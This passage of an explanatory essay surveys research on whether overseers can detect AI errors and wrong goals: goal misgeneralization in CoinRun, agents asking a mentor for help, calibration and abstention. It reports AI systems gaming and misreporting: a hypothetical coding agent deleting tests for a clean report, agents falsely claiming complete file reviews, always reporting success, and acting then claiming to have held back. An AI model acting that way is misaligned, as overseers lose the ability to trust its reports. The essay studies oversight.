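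Errors that an agent repeats in nearly every run limit these gains. Mehta classed 61% of Claude's errors as consistent, against 25% of Llama's. Claude was the most accurate and most consistent of the four models, so disagreement between runs was less useful for detecting the errors it still made. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent errors were acceptable answers that the automatic grader rejected because of their wording, such as "Kelly Osbourne" instead of "Kelly Lee Osbourne".

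In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan and colleagues studied wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. These errors stayed as common or became more common as models grew, and all four detection methods they tested performed poorly on them. One method, which measures how much the meaning of the answers varies across samples, did slightly worse than chance on these errors.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) gives more direct evidence on reasoning. It tests the same Qwen3 models with and without a written chain of reasoning, across two model sizes and five benchmarks, with eight answers to each problem. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 13 percentage points. When only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice are counted, the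 chance rose in all nine comparisons with enough data.

This result is compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found, although it looks like the opposite. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter reasoning. Their measures also differ, because Althoubi looks only at the wrong answers, while Hägele and colleagues count changes between right and wrong answers as variance. If a model gets a problem right half the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, its wrong answers are perfectly concentrated, yet an overseer who samples it several times will probably get both answers.

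In Althoubi's data, reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. So reasoning leaves fewer errors for an overseer to catch, but the answers are more likely to agree when they are wrong.

The answer probability did no better. In the smaller of the two models, a higher probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off, but with wrong answers when it was on. According to Althoubi, the chain of reasoning settles on an answer before the model writes it down, so the probability reflects how firmly the model has committed to that answer. The title of Kumaran's 2026 paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, makes a similar point about stated confidence.

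These are mostly errors of fact or calculation, and repeating the same wrong sum doesn't mean that a model is aiming for it. A model can make the same error consistently because it has a wrong goal, a mistaken belief or a gap in ability. To tell these apart, an overseer has to infer the model's aim from its behaviour.

### Can behaviour separate a mistake from an intention?

An overseer generally cannot infer a policy's goal from its actions without assuming something about how the policy turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. The proof treats a person as a policy, so it also applies to a person watching a machine.

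An agent can be modeled as a *reward function* R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. An observer sees only the policy π, and any pair of p and R with p(R) = π explains it perfectly.

Take the coding agent at the moment when it can fix the code or delete the tests, and suppose it always deletes them. At least three explanations fit:

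| Reward for fixing the code | Reward for deleting the tests | How the planner chooses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the highest reward | Deletes |
| 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Deletes |
| 0 | 0 | Always deletes, whatever the reward | Deletes |

The first agent aims to remove the tests. The second aims to write working code but always chooses the worst action for that goal. The third has no goal. The construction in the last row works for every reward function, because a planner that ignores the reward function can produce any policy. This gives Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem, which states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The second row also generalises, because if a planner and a reward function explain the behaviour, reversing both also explains it.

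More observation doesn't help, because the problem remains even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. The same problem limits the test of placing an agent where two aims would lead to different actions. The test works if the agent is competent enough to follow its aim there, but an observer who doesn't assume this can always attribute the result to a defect in the agent's planner.

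Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation favours the wrong candidates, even though the second and third rows look contrived. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy. Saying that the agent wants nothing and just does what it does adds almost nothing to that minimum. A realistic account also has to specify which biases the agent has, how strong they are and when they apply, so it is probably longer, though this is a conjecture, which they support with evidence about how complicated and variable human judgements of rationality are. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a few symbols, so simplicity doesn't distinguish a plausible aim from its exact opposite either.

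Their more lifelike example is a poker hand. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold both tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident betting that he holds them. If Bob turns over two tens, Alice has either made a mistake or got what she wanted, and we can't tell which from her call alone.

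Armstrong and Mindermann accept that, in practice, people could find out what Alice is after by watching her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. People often agree when they judge each other's aims, but only because they already share assumptions about what a roughly rational person does. These assumptions don't come from the observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small number of them would be enough to infer the rest from data. The other way to find out Alice's aim is to inspect how she makes decisions. If Alice were a program, one version would estimate the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. Even then, anyone reading the program would have to trust that a variable called "card estimate" really is one.

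The doctoral thesis of Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, shows how much an observer can get from such assumptions. The method needs a model of the environment and a candidate goal, and it assumes that an agent with that goal would act close to optimally. It then compares three probabilities of reaching the goal: P_max for an agent that does its best to reach it, P_min for one that does its best to avoid it, and P_ag for the actual agent. Two numbers follow:

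agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_ag − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose a coding agent could ensure either that a test file survives or that it disappears, and the file disappears in 90% of its runs. Agency is 1 and the intention quotient is 0.9, which is substantial evidence that the agent was trying to remove the file. Now suppose a car is skidding toward a wall, and the driving software can only vary the probability of a crash between 0.90 and 0.95. If the actual probability is 0.95, the intention quotient is 1, but agency is only 0.05, so the evidence that the software was trying to hit the wall is weak. Cano Córdoba proposes weighting each moment by its agency and, if the evidence is still thin, testing the agent in similar situations that did not occur.

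Cano Córdoba claims to measure only evidence of intention, since an agent that acts at random could score highly by chance. An agent that deletes a test because it wrongly believes the test is obsolete would get the same score as one that deletes it to get a clean report. The method can also test only for goals that someone has already thought of.

The assumption that an agent acts near-optimally is also least safe on long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most inconsistency. An agent that causes damage in a third of its runs on such a task may be clumsily pursuing either a bad goal or a good one. An observer who assumes near-optimal action has ruled out both explanations.

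## What happened when an agent with the wrong goal was allowed to ask for help?

If the argument so far is right, an agent with a wrong goal will often fail to ask for help when help matters. Researchers have tested this in CoinRun, the video game mentioned earlier, where they know the intended goal and can create levels that reveal a wrong one.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past gaps, walls and enemies to reach a coin. The levels were randomly generated, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent earned a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward was correct. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the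 enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Both "go right" and "get to the wall" would explain this, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. They also looked at the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates how much reward to expect and guides the policy's training. Its estimates peaked just before the wall, and across 950 images, the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The estimates would have been high at a wall with no coin, yet a designer might well use them as a confidence score because they are the system's own forecast of success.

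The agent collected some of the moved coins, mostly because they were in its way. But Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see the coin would have.

One way to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill is to compare how likely the behaviour would be if the agent were pursuing one of a set of possible goals with how likely it would be under a policy without a goal. If the first probability is higher and the reward is low, the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. In a test on a small grid world, the possible goals were all the accessible squares. A policy that reliably walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting point was moved had a probability of 0.07. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

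Running past a coin does no harm, but *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a more harmful case. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than it would have by moving at random. Its past reward was one of its inputs, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem.

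### Help for one step at a time

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues appear to have been the first to test whether asking for help reduces this kind of failure (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). They trained one agent with the coin at the right end of each level and a second agent, the expert, with the coin in random places. The expert stood in for a human supervisor. The first agent then played levels with moved coins, using 1,000 random seeds. Whenever the first agent's uncertainty passed a threshold, the expert chose its action for that step only.

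Trinh and colleagues compared methods that asked for help in the same share of steps, instead of subtracting the cost of a supervisor's time from the reward, because that cost varies so much between applications.

The experiments tested five scores based on the agent's action probabilities. Two were the probabilities of the most likely action and of the action the agent sampled. Two more used the raw network outputs behind those probabilities. The fifth was entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many actions.

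Each score's thresholds were percentiles of its values during the agent's normal play in the training levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest action probability, the agent asks for help whenever it is less sure than it was in 80% of training steps. In the test levels, it asked in very nearly 20% of steps, and the rates for other percentiles matched just as closely. This is already a bad sign, because the agent would have asked more often if moving the coin had made it less sure overall.

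All five scores led to better results than no help, even when the agent asked very rarely, with no significant difference between them. But the agent asked mostly at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent notices at the wall that the level isn't ending as expected. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended there, so the agent had never had to learn what to do next. Either way, the agent was confident while making the mistake because it had learned how to keep going right.

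Trinh and colleagues then looked for unusual observations instead of actions the agent was unsure about. They used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to fit normal observations into the smallest possible sphere. The farther a new observation falls from the centre, the more unusual it is. One version used the game image, and the other used the agent's internal features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network. The image version barely beat the action scores, possibly because the coin takes up so few pixels. The version with internal features was clearly better.

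However, an agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than the agents that used action scores and about as well as those with an anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests help because many of them come early, while the expert can still guide the agent to the coin. The detector that used internal features also spread its requests over the whole level, and the researchers found no link between those requests and the coin's appearance. Its advantage over the action scores may therefore have come from timing rather than from recognising anything unusual. An overseer can get the same timing from random audits, without relying on the agent's uncertainty.

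### Did the agent represent the coin?

To see how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on levels with moved coins. Designers normally couldn't do this, because they don't have the situations their training failed to cover. At each step, a controller chose between the agent's action and the expert's. One controller received the game image, and the other received only the agent's internal features. Both did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone.

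The controller that saw the image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller that saw the features asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It asked near ledges, where the expert could show whether to jump and how far. The coin was often on a ledge in its training levels, so asking there was a good way to get coins without recognising them.

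Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features did not represent the coin, which the agent could ignore in training because running right was enough to get the reward. This would explain why neither kind of score worked. The network calculates its action probabilities from these features, so if they leave out the coin, the probabilities can't respond to it. Neither a different threshold nor a better anomaly detector using the same features would help.

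The controller's failure to use the coin doesn't prove that the features held no trace of it, because the controller had a good strategy that didn't need the coin. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is on the screen. Agents in Langosco and colleagues' experiment had a slight tendency to collect coins, which suggests that some agents of this kind respond to the coin a little. The safer conclusion is that the features contained too little information about the coin to be useful for deciding when to ask.

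It is also unclear how far this explanation extends beyond small networks trained on one game. A coding agent that deletes a test file must represent the file in some way to pick it out. Its features would then contain the relevant fact, but the agent might still have no doubt about what to do with it.

### Help for the rest of the level

Help for a single step does little when the agent is at the wall. The expert may take one step back toward the coin, but the agent then turns around and heads right again. In a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), the expert therefore takes control for the rest of the level after the agent's first request. Plaut, who worked on both studies, argues that this suits high-stakes uses, where a mentor should take over whenever there is substantial doubt.

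Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asks for help when its highest action probability falls below a threshold, and in the other, it asks with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated methods, including the anomaly detector and an ensemble of networks used to estimate uncertainty, did no better than chance.

This does not reverse the 2024 finding that random requests beat action probabilities, because "random" refers to different methods in the two studies. In 2024, it meant asking with a fixed probability at every step, which the follow-up calls the heuristic. In the follow-up, it means deciding by chance at the start of each level whether the expert will play that level. The 2024 baseline is still among the best methods, and the highest action probability has caught up with it. The handover probably explains much of this change, because even a request at the wall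 now gives the expert time to go back for the coin.

A request that ignores the screen can still beat chance because failed attempts last longer. Suppose an agent asks with a probability of 0.2% at each step. If it reaches the coin after 60 steps, the chance that it has asked by then is

1 − 0.998^60 ≈ 11%

If it misses the coin and stays at the wall until the level times out after 1,000 steps, the chance is

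1 − 0.998^1000 ≈ 86%

Most requests therefore come in levels where the agent needs help, although the method uses no information about coins. Plaut describes it as a rule of thumb that if you have worked on a task for a while without solving it, you should probably ask for help.

Plaut also points out that this works only because the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun, and suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal. If the agent in the example died at the wall after 60 steps, the chance that it would have asked in time would be 11%, the same as in the levels where it succeeds. The method would then be no better than deciding at random at the start whether to ask. Using the highest action probability would probably also work less well if the agent were still uncertain mainly at the wall. In Shah and colleagues' example, the agent would already have lost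 reward by the time such a method led it to ask, and a coding agent might already have deleted the tests.

Plaut describes the success of all the methods as moderate at best, even when the wrong goal was harmless. The methods also had limited room to improve, since the average scores on Plaut's chart range from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10. The poor result for anomaly detectors may not carry over to other settings, because researchers usually test them on more obvious changes than a small yellow object in a new place. Plaut and colleagues have proved that an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor, but their proof assumes that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is, which these detectors failed to do.

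The experiments favored the method in some ways. The expert had trained on the test levels and answered at once, and the researchers read the action probabilities directly from the network. The agent also had no notion of an overseer to deceive, so its failure to ask at the right time wasn't an attempt to hide anything. But the agent couldn't learn from the expert's actions, which might have corrected its goal over time.

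Plaut knows of no demonstration of goal misgeneralization outside video games, but Shah and colleagues describe one that involves asking for help, in an early large language model called Gopher. They gave Gopher ten examples of arithmetic problems with exactly two unknown variables, in which the model asks the user for each value before answering. Gopher then asked the right questions on problems with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" The examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something before answering". An agent that learns to request help from examples could pick up a similarly wrong rule, and then even its requests would be poor evidence of doubt.

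### Training that makes the wrong goal fail

Designers can also try to stop the agent from learning the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, but they already knew that the coin's position was what they needed to vary. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, are trying to predict from an agent's training history how its goal will carry over to new environments. They studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and more than 250 test environments, and identified salient features as one influence.

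*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that doesn't require designers to know the wrong goal in advance. Its main example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. The mouse can learn to go to the cheese or to the corner, and only levels with the cheese elsewhere reveal which it learned.

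Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 point in each of those levels, so its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best score, it may produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in general, a policy that fully pursues the wrong goal can count as good enough if the share of levels where the right and wrong goals differ is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

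Their alternative is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score on a level and the policy's score:

regret = best possible score − policy's score

The adversary would respond to a mouse that goes to the corner by choosing only levels where the cheese is elsewhere. The average regret could then be close to 1 instead of 0.01, which is large enough to influence training. *Minimax-regret training* aims for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of this minimum, the policy's average score is also within ε of the best possible for any mix of the available levels. This bound assumes that the policy can observe the whole level, and is slightly weaker if it can't.

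In practice, the adversary has to find the revealing levels and estimate the regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds. To learn the right goal, ordinary training needed about 10% of levels to be revealing in two of the worlds and 1% in the third. In the maze with the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method they tried was already reliable at 1%. The best method combined an adversary that edits levels with exact knowledge of the best possible score. It was robust in all three worlds at every nonzero share of revealing levels they tested, down to one in 100,000.

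Designers usually don't know the best possible score, so a more realistic adversary uses the highest score the agent has ever reached on a level. This estimate can fail badly, because if the mouse has never found the cheese in a level, its highest score there is zero and its regret appears to be zero too. In one of the two worlds where ordinary training needed about 10% revealing levels, the agent collects keys to open chests, and the revealing levels have many keys and few chests. The agent was unlikely to reach high scores there by chance, and the adversary that edits levels did worse than ordinary training when it relied on this estimate.

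The method also needs a reward that is correct in levels that separate the two goals, and designers may not have one for situations they didn't foresee. The adversary must also be able to reach such levels, which it can do even if the original training levels include none, as long as its edits can move the cheese out of the corner. If no level available before deployment separates the goals, Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that designers may need a different approach, and they cite Trinh and colleagues' work on asking for help.

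## How often are capable models confidently wrong?

The agents in CoinRun had learned the wrong goal, but engineers invented abstention for ordinary mistakes, in which a system pursues the right goal but fails to achieve it. A confidence score that detected most ordinary mistakes would be valuable even if it never detected a wrong goal.

Coding agents are convenient to study because a program either passes a set of tests or doesn't. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models of the time 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software that average 107 lines across about four files. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the probability that the first would succeed. It did this once before the work, when it could read the code but not run or change it, and again afterwards, when it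 could see the proposed solution. In a separate condition, the researchers instructed it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before the work | Average estimate after the work | Average estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

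Every average was too high, by 20 to 77 points. Success meant passing the benchmark's tests, so the figures are only about competence.

Estimates that are too high can still be useful if successes get higher estimates than failures, because a reviewer can check the tasks with the lowest estimates first. Kaddour and colleagues measured this with the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Estimates made after the work had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. Estimates made before the work did a little better for all three models (0.62, 0.64 and 0.53), although the agent had less information. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

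A possible explanation is that a plausible solution distracts the agent from how hard the task is. Before starting a task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent gave a 45% chance of success because it would be hard to find the setting's exact name without an outside reference. After seeing a tidy solution, it gave 82%, but the solution failed.

Suppose an overseer reviews only solutions with an estimate below 70%. After an ordinary check, 72% of the failed solutions had an estimate of 70% or more, so the overseer would never see them. When the instructions were to look for bugs, that share fell to 45%, while the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

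The gain seems to have different causes in different models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, looking for bugs lowered the estimates by about 11 points for successes and 12 for failures, so it corrected the scale without adding information about which attempts succeed. Kaddour and colleagues corrected the scale more simply by refitting the original estimates to the known outcomes, which cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But refitting doesn't improve how the estimates rank the attempts. If 35% of attempts succeed and the estimates barely separate them from the failures, most of the corrected estimates must lie near 35%. A threshold of 75% would then send nearly every attempt to a person. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell further for failures than for successes, which would be useful if it held up in a larger sample.

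Changes in Claude's confidence during the work were hardly more informative. Its average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, by which time it was too pessimistic. The estimate fell by 46 points in attempts that went on to succeed and by 38 in attempts that failed. A rule that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted successful attempts at least as readily as failed ones.

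Asking several models did not help much either. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. That low figure may exaggerate the problem, because each model was predicting a different attempt. If a shared prediction of success counts as right only when all three attempts succeed, it can be right on at most 22 tasks, the number Gemini solved. Still, agreement between models from three companies was no reason to skip a review. When told to look for bugs, the models agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of their shared predictions were right.

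### Reports from newer agents

Newer models have replaced all three and solve more tasks. This alone should narrow the gap between predicted and actual success, even if the estimates are no better at separating successes from failures.

Some later studies examine agents' final reports on a task instead of asking for a probability. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), by the Tara Research Team, tested twelve models by asking them to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading: it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. More than half of all runs therefore ended with a misleading report. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read everything.

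The reports contradicted the agents' own records of which files they had opened. The study doesn't establish why, and carelessness or an attempt to deceive could produce the same figures. Either way, an overseer who relied on the agent to report gaps would usually not hear about them.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests one reason for such reports. The agent it tested on business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. The software raised an error when the agent misspelled a field name, but gave no warning when the agent broke a company policy. In one case, the agent invented a rule that damaged LED boards belong in the fridge, and the resulting code ran without errors. The study argues that training on code teaches agents to treat the absence of errors as success. If so, an agent's confidence will be least reliable where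 the environment gives it the least feedback, which is also where a human reviewer could add the most.

### Probabilities and stated confidence can disagree

All of Kaddour and colleagues' estimates are confidence levels that the models stated. The models' internal probabilities may contain more information. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested this on 14 chat models and five sets of multiple-choice questions, recording the probability each model assigned to the letter it chose.

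These probabilities were consistently too high, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. But the probabilities tended to be higher for right answers, and this tendency was much stronger in the more accurate models. As measured by AUROC, it ranged from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which got 29% of the questions right, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which got 87% right. In an extreme case, a model that gave 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would catch every error.

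Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer lost 2 points. Under Chow's rule, a calibrated model should answer only when its probability of being right is above two thirds. Since these models were overconfident, the researchers used 20 questions with known answers to choose each threshold. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2. When a wrong answer lost only 1 point, GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing (73.3 to 73.6), because it made few errors and abstaining on a right answer forfeited as many points as abstaining on a wrong one saved.

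This is good evidence that a simple threshold can catch ordinary errors, but the models are old and answered with a single letter, without writing out their reasoning. The result may not hold for reasoning models, because in Althoubi's more recent experiment, a higher answer probability was associated with wrong answers when the smaller model reasoned first.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) asked four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters how confident they were in their answers. The AUROC of the stated confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the models tended to state higher confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. At 0.28, a wrong answer has the higher stated confidence in about 72% of comparisons with a right one.

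The two studies measured different scores, stated confidence and answer probability. Stated confidence is text, which training can shape separately from whatever determines the answer. The answer probability comes from the calculation that picks the answer. Mason and Anand also measured *token entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. In the same four models, entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.757. In five other models, some far larger, the AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.88.

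The questions also differed. Every multiple-choice question has a right option, but half of Mason and Anand's 200 questions had no right answer because they asked about invented people, made-up citations or future events. Models often answer such questions fluently, which may be why their stated confidence tended to be higher when they were wrong. In principle, an overseer could use this pattern by reviewing the most confident answers first. That would be risky with a different mix of questions, because Kaddour and colleagues found that higher stated confidence on coding tasks was weakly associated with being correct.

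Mason and Anand estimated how much entropy would help when only some responses can be checked. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were acceptable. Checking the 30% most suspect by entropy raised this to 90.2%, a modest advantage over the 87.6% reached by choosing by response length. Checking a random 30% would find about 30% of the errors and raise the figure to 83%.

Checking only high-entropy responses can also miss invented citations, because for citations low entropy was a sign of fabrication. The paper is unclear about the direction even in general, since one chart's caption says fabricated answers have higher entropy than factual ones and another's says they have lower entropy. An overseer would need labelled examples from the intended use to know which responses to check.

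Mason and Anand prove that no model can be honest in every possible world if it sees only the question. Their example asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The model should give the conclusion if the study exists and abstain if it doesn't, but the question is the same in both cases. The proof is valid, but it holds the model fixed while the world changes. If the study existed, it might have been in the model's training data, and the model's probabilities would then probably differ. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a confidence score that is informative about the world in which the model was trained.

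### Training for helpful answers makes errors look more certain

Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that models trained only to predict text were well calibrated. Plaut and colleagues concluded that *post-training*, which turns such a model into a chat assistant, distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, before and after post-training, and counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token.

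Each model made between 38 and 104 of these confident errors before post-training and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards, 10 to 35 times as many. Confident right answers also became more common, but a larger share of confident answers were wrong. Before post-training, 3% to 4% of the answers with a probability of at least 95% were wrong, which is about what those probabilities imply. Afterwards, 11% to 26% were wrong.

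The exact multiples are doubtful because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise 35-fold in one table and tenfold in another. The evidence that confident errors increase is much stronger. Two people checked 500 of them without knowing which model had made them, and found that 98.6% were real mistakes rather than faults in the automatic grading. The increase was smaller but still present when the researchers removed the chat formatting and gave the trained models bare questions.

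In one family of models with public intermediate versions, confident errors increased at every stage of post-training. There were 63 in the original model, 258 after it learned to imitate example answers, 621 after it learned from people's preferences between answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

Huang and colleagues trace part of this to the formula for learning from preferences. For each pair of answers, the loss is

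loss = ln(1 + e^(−βΔ))

Here Δ measures how far training has raised the preferred answer relative to the other one, and β is a positive constant. The loss never reaches zero, and a larger Δ always lowers it, even if the model has no knowledge that would tell the answers apart. Capping Δ reduced confident errors by 35% after eight passes through the data, but by only 2.4% after one. The formula also can't explain the increase at the first stage, because that stage doesn't use it.

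A confidence threshold still makes these models more accurate on the questions they answer. After post-training, Mistral-7B got 42% of all questions right, but about 75% of those it answered with at least 95% probability. With a threshold at 95%, however, it would abstain on three questions in four, and about a quarter of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

A stricter abstention rule helps only a little. When Huang and colleagues removed the least certain fifth of the answers that had already passed the 95% threshold, accuracy rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. For every 100 confident answers from Mistral-7B, a reviewer who checked the 20 least certain would find about 8 of the 25 errors, compared with 5 if the 20 were chosen at random. Repeated sampling was even worse at identifying these errors, with an AUROC barely above the 0.5 expected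 by chance, because the models usually gave the same wrong answer again.

Developers may have little reason to correct this if their benchmarks don't reward expressing doubt. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, notes that on MMLU, which has four options per question, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing. Under Plaut and colleagues' scoring, which deducts 2 points for an error, the same guess would lose 1.25 points on average. Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. He also cites a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, but that average comes from only two pairs of models, so it is suggestive at most.

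### Telling agents when to quit

The most encouraging evidence for abstention comes from an experiment in which agents needed no numerical score. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) found that explicit instructions about when to quit raised safety by 0.40 points with little loss of helpfulness, while merely telling agents that they could quit raised it by 0.17. Plaut cites this experiment in arguing for agent-requested supervision.

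In one task, a user asked an agent to send a whole Bitcoin balance to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. When the agent was told nothing about quitting, it assumed the first address was right and sent the money. When told it could quit, it recognised the ambiguity but still sent the money. When told to quit if it needed more information to act safely, it stopped and asked which address to use.

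Besides the missing control that Plaut acknowledges, safety instructions without the option to quit, the experiment had no group that quit at random equally often, and this omission may matter more. The safety scale gives full marks to an agent that takes no risky action, so an agent that quits immediately gets a 3. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1.01 without the option, and 2.22 with the full instructions, under which it quit 72% of the tasks. If it had quit a random 72% at the outset and handled the others as before, its expected score would have been

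0.72 × 3 + 0.28 × 1.01 ≈ 2.44

This is higher than its measured score. The same calculation gives a higher score than the measured one for all six models that quit more than 15% of the tasks, perhaps because some of them quit only after taking a risky step. GPT-5's result is more hopeful. It quit 12% of the tasks and scored 2.11, above the calculated 1.93.

The small loss of helpfulness also depends on the grading. If quitting earned nothing, full marks on every other task would have given Claude 4 Sonnet an average helpfulness score of only 0.83. It averaged 1.03, so the grader, another language model, must have given credit for quitting. That is sensible when a user has left out something important, but all 144 tasks had vague instructions, and the simulator was designed to make failure likely. Bonagiri and colleagues show that explicit instructions can make agents stop and that stopping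 prevents harm. Their results are weak evidence of whether agents can tell when to stop, because stopping was not clearly wrong on any task.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies such tasks. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of task versions. The agent should carry out one version, and should refuse or ask a question in the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing fact, a contradiction between two records or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero. One that chooses between acting and stopping at random would score at most 25%.

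None of the 17 models passed 60% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The best were Gemini 3.1 Pro at 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%, both newer than the models Kaddour and colleagues tested. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline. They were no more likely to decline when the task would change something, such as by deleting a file, than when it would only retrieve information.

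The agent abstained properly in about 60% of the runs in which it should have. The failures in the rest varied in severity. In 18% of runs, the agent took no harmful action but never explained that there was a problem. In 20% it went ahead, and in 3% it acted and then claimed to have held back. Some agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. When the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the relevant information, so a better search for facts would not have been enough to prevent them.

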